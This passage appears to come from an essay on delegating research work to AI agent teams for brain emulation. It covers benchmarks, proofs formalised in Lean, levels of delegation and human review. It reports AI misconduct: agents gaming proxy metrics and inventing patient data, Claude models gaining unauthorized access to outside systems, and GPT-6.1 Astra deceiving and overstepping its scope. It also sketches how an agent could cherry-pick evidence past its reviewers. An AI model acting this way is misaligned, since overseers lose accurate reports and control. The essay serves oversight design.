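The coordinator alone added little and lowered the score in four of the ten fields. Memory added more. With both, the system beat the basic agent in every field, though by only 0.02 points in materials science.

The last row uses the highest score in each field from several rounds, so chance could explain much of what appears to be the biggest improvement. If an unchanged system's score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five runs would average about 3.5 points above the mean, which is nearly the whole gain from the third row to the fourth.

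Another test comes closer to choosing the next experiment. Each system saw results for half of a pool of antibodies and had to pick the most promising tenth of the other half. Picking at random would find about 10% of the best ones. SCION found 37%, and the best rival found 28%. Another rival, ARIS, found 18% using the same AI model as SCION, so the way a system organizes its work can matter a lot. But the test had only one round of selection, and the answers were already in a database. Connecting SCION to automated laboratories is planned but has not yet been done.

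### A team without a coordinator

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) designed a system without a coordinator because a plan made at the start of a long project can turn out to be wrong. The system usually has nine agents, three that analyze results and six that run experiments. They all read and write a shared record that contains the best program so far and every experiment, including failures. Agents propose experiments in a forum, and others criticize the proposals before any agent spends computing time on them. The agents form teams around promising ideas, and when a team stops making progress, they reopen the discussion and can regroup.

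The researchers compared this team with Autoresearch, a single-agent system, using the same AI model and the same budget for experiments. On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the team ranked on average at the 74th percentile of human entries, and the single agent at the 66th. More than four-fifths of the difference came from the nine drug-discovery tasks. The two systems tied in protein engineering.

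The team did better than the single agent on a longer search, in which agents tried to improve the training of a small language model. The team needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took the single agent 65. Both systems then started from a program that the team had already improved, and both had the same list of ideas that hadn't worked. The team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, and the single agent found none in 100.

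Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, and the results differed by task. In predicting how cells communicate, agents that worked in isolation scored 0.435, compared with 0.924 for the full team. But in predicting whether a drug would block a certain heart channel, isolated agents scored 0.853, almost as well as the full team's 0.867. Teams that lacked just the analysts, the mutual criticism or the ability to regroup did worse than the isolated agents, scoring between 0.738 and 0.819.

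The agents' reasoning also takes time. The team ran its experiments 1.52 times as fast with two processors as with one, and 2.18 times as fast with four. Gao and colleagues explain that extra processors don't speed up the agents' reasoning. By Amdahl's law, these speedups imply that reasoning takes about 30% of the time with one processor, so even unlimited processors would make the work only three to four times as fast. Agents can therefore become the slow step, just as people can. However, each training run lasts five minutes, so the reasoning takes only about two minutes per run, which would hardly matter in a program where researchers wait months for a microscope.

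A harder problem for brain emulation is that agents improve whatever they measure. In one project, the team set out to improve how a program ranks mutations by their predicted effects on proteins, and raised the average correlation with experiments from 0.657 to 0.700 across 217 datasets. But the average error in the predicted values rose slightly, because nobody had asked the agents to reduce it. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people and agents work together in science, lists "proxy optimization" as one of five recurring failures. An agent told to make a fly brain model match recorded activity could easily do so with the wrong wiring.

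### Letting agents choose who acts next

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?*, tested whether agents should follow a fixed workflow or decide as they go. They added features in stages to three existing AI-scientist systems, keeping each system's agents, tools and AI model the same. Agents could first exchange messages, then also choose which agent acted next. In the last version, each agent also received a written assignment, and a verifier checked the files it produced. These are the average scores on ResearchClawBench.

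| Version | ARK | Agent Laboratory | EvoScientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original workflow | 16.66 | 5.47 | 15.99 |
| Agents exchange messages | 17.40 | 9.63 | 12.07 |
| Agents choose who acts next | 18.42 | 12.08 | 18.53 |
| Assignments and checks added | 17.98 | 9.88 | 15.96 |

Choosing which agent acts next gave the best average score in all three systems, and adding checks lowered it. But the researchers ran each version only once per task, and a single physics task accounts for most of the drop in two of the systems. Without that task, the checks lowered Agent Laboratory's average score by only 0.2 points instead of 2.2, and slightly raised EvoScientist's. On five tasks from another benchmark, the version with checks did best.

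The checks were also weak. The verifier's verdict went to the next agent as advice, and a negative one never stopped the work or sent it back. The study therefore provides little evidence about checks that can reject a result.

On one of the two neuroscience tasks, all three systems scored highest with the checks, and each scored lower when agents chose who acted next than with its original workflow. On the other task, all three scored lower with the checks than without them. No system scored above 14 on either task.

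The logs are more informative than the averages. In the physics task, a reviewing agent noticed that EvoScientist's report gave a standard error of 0.011 where the data gave 0.015. A planning agent found a plausible cause and proposed a fix. The system then called the planner repeatedly until it ran out of steps, without making the comparatively easy change to the code.

In one of the neuroscience tasks, EvoScientist's own reviewer gave the work 8 out of 10 because the numbers in the report agreed with the code, even though the report left out required comparisons between laboratories, sexes and environments. In a medical task, Agent Laboratory analyzed ten made-up patients instead of the seven real ones it had data for. Luo and colleagues had found similar substitutions in older systems. Liang and colleagues call it "procedural drift" when an agent departs from the intended procedure but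 its final output still looks successful. Checking the report against the code can't catch such drift, because both describe the same wrong analysis.

### A team that waits for approval

Two astronomers, Gebran and Bentley (2026), kept much closer control over their agents. In *AI Agents as a Research Team*, they used an orchestrator and eight specialist bots to develop a neural network that predicts a star's spectrum from its temperature, composition and other properties. The orchestrator proposed each milestone, and the bots started only after the astronomers approved it.

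The bots caught a typical integration error. The data had to be rescaled before the network could use it, and one evaluation used different scaling settings from training. The average error in that evaluation was about 0.024, compared with 0.0037 when the settings matched. The two evaluations also differed in numerical precision, so the scaling may not explain the whole difference. Someone who saw only the first number might have spent days trying to improve a network that already worked.

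The bots found another problem they couldn't settle. As magnesium in a cool star increased, the predicted spectrum didn't change steadily in one direction. This could be real physics or a fault in the network, and finding out would require new calculations with the program that simulates spectra. The astronomers decided to publish the result with a warning.

Gebran and Bentley estimate that the analysis, figures and first draft took less than a week, starting from data and notebooks they already had. They didn't compare this with how long people would have taken, and their account relies on a summary that the orchestrator wrote afterward. The case is a useful example of what agents can catch, but weak evidence that they save time.

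### Two very large proofs

Teams of AI agents have integrated far more parts in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude rewrote a version of that proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Anthropic, the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code.

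The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has a five-year grant to do the same job. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The result is a good test of integration partly because the main argument was already known. The agents had to fill in thousands of missing steps and make results from several branches of mathematics fit together.

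Their first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving them to Prove2Me, a platform that members of Columbia University's DAPLab built with two colleagues. The laboratory describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements that people and agents can work on in parallel (DAPLab, 2026).

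Each statement in the tree linked to the statements its proof depended on. The goal went in at the top on the first day, and the agents worked out which statements they would need to prove it, then which they would need to prove those. Any agent could see from the tree which statements still lacked a proof. The platform also stored a plain-language description of each statement so agents could find and reuse one another's work.

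People wrote only the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem and occasionally suggested priorities. Excerpts from the agents' reasoning in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* show that they did the rest of the planning. The agents' forecasts of how long work would take were poor, but they could revise them within hours. On the fourth day, one agent examined a statement that another had expected to take days, realized that the proof needed a result estimated to take months, and started looking for a shortcut. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem, and the agents finished it that evening.

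Two months later, the company Axiom Math finished an even larger project, formalizing the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite ones. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean.

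People did more of the integration here than in the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and they gave the agents a blueprint of the proof at the start. The project drew on 715 papers and books. It also uncovered a problem in a published argument for one of the main theorems, so the final proof uses a different argument there.

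A team led from Tsinghua University had been working on parts of the same classification since January 2026. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes how the team's system read the original literature, worked out what depended on what and resolved a conflict between the definitions in two classic sources. Agents worked on independent statements in parallel, which made the project 4.2 times as fast. They made changes one at a time when those changes could affect the whole project. When something was doubtful, the system paused and asked people.

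These projects involved all four parts of integration. Agents translated old papers into one language, checked one another's work, dealt with conflicting sources and often chose what to do next. A brain-emulation program also has to combine work from many laboratories with different conventions.

### What the proof checker made possible

Without Lean, errors would have accumulated. Suppose a project has 100 steps and agents get each one right 90% of the time. If nobody checks the work until the end, only about one in 38,000 attempts at the whole project will get every step right. If a perfect checker tests each step as it is finished, the agents repeat only the steps that fail, and they complete the project in about 111 steps, including repeats.

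Lean comes close to being that checker. It is fast enough for agents to try repeatedly, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows. An agent can therefore build on another agent's theorem without knowing how reliable that agent is. The final Fermat proof uses 29,511 theorems, and two other programs independently checked the result.

But Lean doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving. Agents could waste days trying to prove a false statement, or prove a true one that doesn't help. In the Fermat project, the agents usually checked that a new statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's planned proof, and the second agent dropped the plan.

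If such a check failed, the agents would lose time, but the final theorem couldn't become false, because its proof works only if everything it relies on also holds. People could therefore trust the result after reading one line and confirming that it matched what Fermat meant. The classification takes more reading because its final statement has to define every family of groups on the list, along with 26 exceptional groups.

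### What neuroscience has instead

Neuroscientists have several kinds of check, but the fast ones test only part of what matters. The waiting times here are rough.

| Check | Wait for an answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a file's format | Seconds | Wrong data in the right format |
| Comparison with neurons people have verified | Minutes to hours | Errors that the verified neurons don't contain |
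| Prediction of recordings held back for testing | Hours to days | Wrong wiring that produces the right activity |
| Experiment on another animal | Weeks to months | Differences between the two animals |

A brain-emulation program can't make up for poor checks along the way with one good test at the end, because a fly model that walks and grooms like a fly doesn't necessarily have correct synapses. This is the biggest difference from mathematics, where a correct proof of Fermat's theorem guarantees that all the steps it uses are correct.

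The checks along the way also make mistakes. MICrONS's automatic cell matches agreed with the experts 89% of the time. If that is how often they are right, and errors are independent, all ten matches in a ten-cell circuit would be right only about 31% of the time. An agent could not improve this by rerunning the matching software unless it had other evidence about which matches were wrong.

Waiting for experiments would also slow agents down. In the Tsinghua team's project, the longest chain of statements that depended on one another had 458 levels. The project took just over six months, so each level took at most about ten hours on average. If each level had required a batch of neurons to mature for three months, the chain would have taken almost 115 years. An emulation program should need far fewer sequential steps, but agents can't retry them as freely.

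Agents also have trouble using laboratory equipment. In *Bohrium + SciMaster*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that most scientific software and laboratory systems aren't ready for agents because their designers expected people to use them. The systems have nonstandard interfaces and don't always report their state. To replace the Allen Institute staff who watched the cutting machine, an agent would need cameras or sensors that gave it the information the staff used.

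Zhang and colleagues describe a platform that gives literature, computing and laboratory equipment a common interface, with an orchestrator on top. They report that some projects using it finished tens or hundreds of times faster, but the company that led the work charges for some of the platform's services. The agent version of MOFA, the materials-screening system, is more typical of what agents do now. According to Pauloski and colleagues, it copes better when computers become unavailable or the workload changes, but still leaves the laboratory work to chemists.

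Some parts of brain emulation are closer to mathematics than others because their results are easier to check. Agents that improve segmentation software can test each version against neurons people have already traced, much as Gao and colleagues' agents tested each new training program. Agents could also track which results depend on which, even without a perfect checker. When a proofreader separates neuron A from neuron B, a tree like Prove2Me's would show which synapse estimates, model fits and tests need repeating.

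### How much control people have handed over

People gave agents the most freedom where software could reject bad work. Anthropic's researchers set the goal and left nearly everything else to the agents. The Tsinghua team's system sent doubtful cases to people, and Gebran and Bentley approved every milestone. But Axiom also had the proof checker Lean, and its staff still directed the agents, so people don't always hand over control when a good checker allows it.

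According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The figure doesn't measure how much time people spent, since steering could mean typing a sentence or working with the agent all afternoon. A neuroscience laboratory would probably hand over less work to AI, because DeepMind has excellent AI and software developers can test results quickly and undo most mistakes.

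One reason to keep people involved is that AI isn't yet good at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave AI models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time. A model that guessed would get at least 60% about one time in 25, so the best of several models might reach that score by luck. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and one below it.

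Proposals are hard to judge because they often have different goals, and experts don't fully agree on them. Many decisions in an emulation program are narrower, such as choosing which of 100 suspicious neurons to re-examine first. That choice is more like picking antibodies, a task where SCION had earlier results to learn from and a clear measure of success, and did much better than chance. Deciding whether to spend five years scanning a mouse brain with one set of stains is closer to judging proposals, and there is no good evidence that agents should make that decision.

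### One general agent or many limited ones

The word "specialist" is a little misleading for most of these systems. SCION's agents share the same underlying software and differ in their instructions, tools and memory. Gao and colleagues' agents all ran on the same version of Claude, and so did the agents in the Fermat project. Gebran and Bentley point out that giving bots different roles doesn't make their judgments independent, which fits Barnett's warning about shared faults.

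The results also don't test Drexler's claim that a coordinator needs little of the specialists' knowledge, because the coordinator is a copy of the specialists and knows everything they know.

The studies do compare single agents with teams of agents, and the teams usually did better. Some of that advantage may come from using more AI. Gao and colleagues gave both sides the same number of experiments, but the team used more computing for its reasoning. Zheng and colleagues never tested a single agent with SCION's memory, so their results don't show whether such an agent would have done as well as the group.

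The shared record seems to matter more than a coordinating agent. Memory added more to SCION's score than the coordinator. Gao and colleagues' team of agents had no coordinator, only a simple program that kept reactivating them. The Fermat agents failed when they lost track of the project and succeeded once they had a tree of statements to consult. But a record isn't always enough, since the single agent with the list of failed ideas found no improvements where the team found seven.

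On this evidence, a brain-emulation program would do best to use a general model in many limited roles, narrow tools for jobs such as segmentation, and ordinary software to schedule the work. The general model would investigate problems that no script anticipates, such as motor neuron M's false firing, and could do so with permission only to read the data and suggest an experiment.

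## What authority an integrating agent needs and what people can still supervise

If an agent can only read data and suggest experiments, people must start every tool and act on every result. Scientists trying to move quickly would want to delegate more. They could let the agent convert and route data, rerun tools and reject their outputs, choose experiments within a budget, or run much of the research program by setting priorities, spending money and commissioning new tools.

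### Four levels of delegation

The times and costs here are rough guesses.

| Authority | Permissions | Time working alone | Likely cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert and route data | Read originals, write copies | Minutes | Hours of computing |
| Rerun tools and reject outputs | Start jobs, mark results as rejected | Hours to days | Days or weeks of work on bad data |
| Choose experiments within a budget | Book equipment, order supplies, use animals under an approved protocol | Weeks to months | Months of work, and some animals |
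| Set priorities, spend money, commission tools | Sign contracts, reassign staff, give new tools access | Months to years | Years, and much of the budget |

An agent that converts and routes data has to know about file formats, units and coordinate systems. It never needs to change an original file, so people can redo a bad conversion from the original. They can also check a random sample of the converted files. If 1% are faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Someone who knows fly anatomy can spot an error that affects every file, like the reversal of left and right in FlyWire's images, with one look.

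Rejecting outputs requires knowledge of how each tool fails, and it gives the agent some power over the evidence. Suppose a faulty segmentation has a 5% chance of passing the quality test by luck, and the agent keeps rerunning the software with new settings until something passes. If the attempts are independent and all faulty, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A segmentation that passes after failed attempts looks as good as one that passed the first time. A person can easily tell them apart if the system logs every attempt and keeps the rejected files.

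The agent might also reject good data. In the fly example, an agent told to make the model agree with the recording could discard the recording of motor neuron M as faulty. People therefore need to check a sample of what the agent rejected as well as what it kept.

Choosing experiments requires understanding the competing explanations, what the laboratory can do, and the rules on animal research. Liang and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark in which language models had to design experiments after reading the background to a study. Some of the plans were original, but many were trivial, infeasible or unrelated to the study's aim. Models have improved a lot since then, but reviewers should still look for these faults. They could ask the agent for one page listing the possible explanations, the result each one predicts, and the cost of the experiment. People have time to read every proposal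 when experiments take months, but if the agent is stimulating a living cell once a second, they can only approve a safe range of currents beforehand.

A budget limits the money the agent can waste, but not the time. A badly chosen batch of neurons might waste $20,000 and three months.

An agent that sets priorities needs to understand the whole field and the program's staff and funders. Its spending is fairly easy to check, but it needs a limit on the total as well as on each purchase. If it can make any purchase under $10,000 without asking, it can spend nearly $3 million in 300 purchases. Commissioning tools is harder to control. If an agent can commission the software that runs a microscope and decide what that software does, it controls the microscope. A person could read the contract and the list of permissions in an afternoon, but it may take years to learn whether the agent chose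 the right priorities.

People can easily overestimate how long an agent can work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes at a given success rate, often 50%. In January 2026, one of the main researchers behind that work warned that this is not how long an AI can work independently (METR, 2026). An agent with a 50% time horizon of a week might finish a task that takes a person a week in only an hour, and it would still fail at such tasks half the time.

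Five months later, METR (2026) reported that agents could recreate complex programs, work that would take people weeks. Programmers can check each copy by comparing its behavior with the original's, but nobody can check a choice of protein stains this way before a scan.

### When to wait for a person

A review delays the program, but it may prevent a longer delay. On average it saves time if

r < p · c · L

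Here r is the delay the review causes, p is the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, c is the probability that the reviewer catches a wrong decision, and L is the time a wrong decision would waste.

Suppose the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes. For a one-day segmentation run, a review prevents an average loss of 72 minutes, so it isn't worth waiting overnight for a review. For a three-month experiment, a review prevents an average loss of about four and a half days, so waiting a day makes sense. For a five-year scan, it prevents an average loss of three months.

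Decisions with large consequences are also rarer. The next table uses made-up but plausible numbers for one year of a brain-emulation program.

| Decision | Number | Review time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversions | 50,000 | 1 minute | 830 |
| Reruns and rejections | 10,000 | 10 minutes | 1,670 |
| Experiments | 50 | 8 hours | 400 |
| Priorities and major spending | 5 | 40 hours | 200 |

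Delegating the conversions, reruns and rejections would free about 2,500 of the 3,100 hours, so the program would get most of the saving without letting the agent choose experiments or set priorities. A program that runs thousands of quick experiments on living cells would have more reason to delegate those choices too.

### A scan that destroys the brain

Suppose a team has spent months recording the brain of one mouse and stimulating its neurons. The next step is to kill the mouse, stain its brain and scan it.

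An agent can safely convert the recordings and put them in the right place, as long as it keeps the originals. It can also rerun the software that finds cells in the films and reject sessions in which the mouse moved too much. If it accepts a blurred session while the mouse is alive, the team can record another one. The agent's permissions are the same after the mouse is dead, but the same mistake is then permanent. A person should therefore check a sample of the accepted sessions before anyone kills the mouse.

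The agent could also choose pilot experiments, within a budget, on tissue from other mice to find out which proteins are worth staining. If it chooses badly, the team loses some tissue and a few weeks.

Starting the scan is a much bigger decision, because it commits 40 to 50 microscopes for about five years. If the current stains give the scan a 60% chance of recording everything the model needs, the expected scanning time, counting failed attempts, is 5/0.6, or 8.3 years. The team could instead spend a year developing better stains first. If that raised the chance to 75%, the expected total would be 1 + 5/0.75, or 7.7 years, so waiting would be worthwhile. At 65%, the total would be 8.7 years, and the team should scan now.

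An agent can do this arithmetic instantly, but the answer depends on whether the true figure is 65% or 75%, and nobody has scanned enough brains to know. A reviewer can't verify the figure either, but can ask which pilot results it came from and what would happen if it were ten points lower.

A spending limit gives little protection here. Turning on the cutting machine costs almost nothing, so an agent could destroy a brain without coming near its budget. The program needs to restrict use of the machine itself, for example with a lock that only a person can open.

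AI developers make a similar distinction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and it covers both monitoring after an action and measures that block an action beforehand. Reading the logs afterward is enough for a segmentation run, which can be repeated, but it can't undo a bad cut to a brain.

The team could also make the decision less final by staining five blocks first, since with expansion microscopy it would cut the mouse brain into about 500 blocks anyway. If the stain failed, the team would lose 1% of the brain, which is within the 5% that the definition of a minimal brain emulation allows. But every fiber running through those blocks would have a gap.

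### The dispute over danger

Critics of general agents can object that choosing experiments and setting priorities take the kind of broad planning that makes an agent dangerous. To run a program for months, an agent has to predict what suppliers, staff and funders will do, and find another way forward when its plan fails. If it can work around a broken microscope, it may also be able to work around a spending limit or a skeptical reviewer. Richard Ngo had a similar worry about an "overseer" that directs other AI services. If the program used such an agent to gain speed, it would be accepting a risk that it had started with narrow tools partly to avoid.

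Drexler and others who favor bounded services reply that a program can delegate planning to an agent without giving up control, as long as the agent has a fixed budget, can use only certain equipment and needs a person's approval for major choices. People can monitor its other decisions without delaying them.

The critics are probably right about the ability, but lower-level agents can have it too. In today's agent systems, the agent that converts files may be a copy of the one that plans experiments. Moving an agent up a level mostly gives it more authority, so even a program that keeps its agents on simple tasks has already taken on some of the risk.

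Recent incidents show how this can go wrong. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems on four occasions. Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard for such tests.

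Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

People disagree about how much to blame the models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic. One is that Anthropic blamed the incidents on the configuration mistake rather than on misaligned goals in a letter to Congress, and later walked the letter back.

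These incidents count against Drexler's defenders, because giving the models a narrow task didn't keep their behavior within bounds. They also count against the other side, because the models didn't need control over money or strategy to do harm, so keeping agents away from the upper levels wouldn't have prevented it. A proper barrier between the models and the internet would have prevented the four incidents in Anthropic's tests, which supports narrow permissions as long as someone sets them up correctly. A neuroscience laboratory would presumably have fewer security engineers than Anthropic and might make such mistakes more often.

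Permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm when one agent holds them together. For example, an agent that can both reject recordings and choose experiments could reject the recordings that contradict the brain model, then choose experiments on circuits where the model already does well. Each decision might look reasonable to a reviewer, and the model would appear to improve. A program could prevent this by giving the two jobs to different agents, much as companies have one person order goods and another approve the payment. That would help less if both agents were copies of the same AI model and made the same mistakes.

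People can keep the task reasonably bounded by controlling what the agent can physically do and keeping its permissions separate. Human approval is a weaker protection because it depends on what the agent tells people and how much they have time to check.

### Evidence from METR and OpenAI

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims that people don't want). Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher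 risk.

This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

If the risk is low mainly because agents have limited ability, that reason weakens as they improve. A brain-emulation program would want more capable agents so it could give them longer tasks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on much more private information and covered AI that does AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

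A model that poses almost no risk of catastrophe could still be careless enough to ruin a mouse brain. METR's findings provide little evidence about that kind of reliability, so a laboratory would need to run its own tests.

A good track record is one way to build trust, but an emulation program would build one slowly. In March, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, partly because weeks of public use had passed without major incidents. Many people use a public model every day, but an emulation program might start only one whole-brain scan in five years.

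OpenAI's experience is more directly relevant to long tasks. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to do more complex tasks with less human help. In September, OpenAI decided not to release it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them.

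Kanchwala (2026) explains in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. METR rates incidents on similar scales, which it calls overreach and deceptiveness. Both matter a lot for delegation. If an agent exceeds its scope, narrow permissions have to stop it. If it also misreports its actions, people may not find out that anything went wrong.

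A newer model can therefore be more useful and less trustworthy than the one it replaces. A program that runs for decades would change models many times, and it should test each new one before giving it the old one's permissions. The case also gives some support to the view that careful testing can keep agents under control, since OpenAI found the problem before the planned release. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

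OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, describes keeping models in isolated environments during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when the company's staff start to use them. A brain emulation program could similarly start an agent in a simulated laboratory, then let it run real software, and only then give it access to instruments.

### Whether approval stays meaningful

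People can't read everything that agents produce. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes per flagged record, human review would have taken about 380 person-years.

A brain-emulation program would have far fewer records. If its software flagged a similar share of the 60,000 routine decisions in the earlier example, about 2%, people would have 1,200 to review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 200 hours a year, which one person could easily manage.

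Flagging works only if the software searches the right records. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 records and found three incidents. It missed the fourth because the AI agent used to find tests with possible internet access overlooked some. Anthropic discovered the gap while gathering records to share with METR, so preparing for outside review was itself useful.

The few large decisions cause a different problem, because they depend on many small ones. Suppose the agent rejects 30 of a pilot study's 200 tissue samples as badly prepared, and a certain protein happens to matter most in those 30. The study then suggests that the protein isn't worth staining. Even if the scientists who approve the scan spent a week carefully discussing a good summary of the other 170 samples, they would still leave out a protein the model needs.

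To catch this, the scientists must be able to trace the conclusion back to the rejected samples and look at some of them. For routine work, Liang and colleagues recommend checking intermediate results and recording how agents used their tools. When findings are disputed, they want systems to preserve the disagreement. An orchestrator that combined three conflicting analyses into one confident recommendation would hide the conflict that reviewers most needed to see.

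A program could also test its reviewers by slipping 20 deliberately flawed proposals in among the real ones each year. If reviewers caught 18, their true detection rate would probably be between 70% and 99%. If they caught only four, approval would have become close to a formality. Even then, a week spent reviewing a five-year scan would be worthwhile. If the agent were wrong 10% of the time and reviewers caught 20% of its errors, review would prevent an average loss of about five weeks.

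That test measures how well people catch ordinary mistakes. An agent that misreported its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, might produce flawed proposals that are much harder to spot than the ones people wrote.
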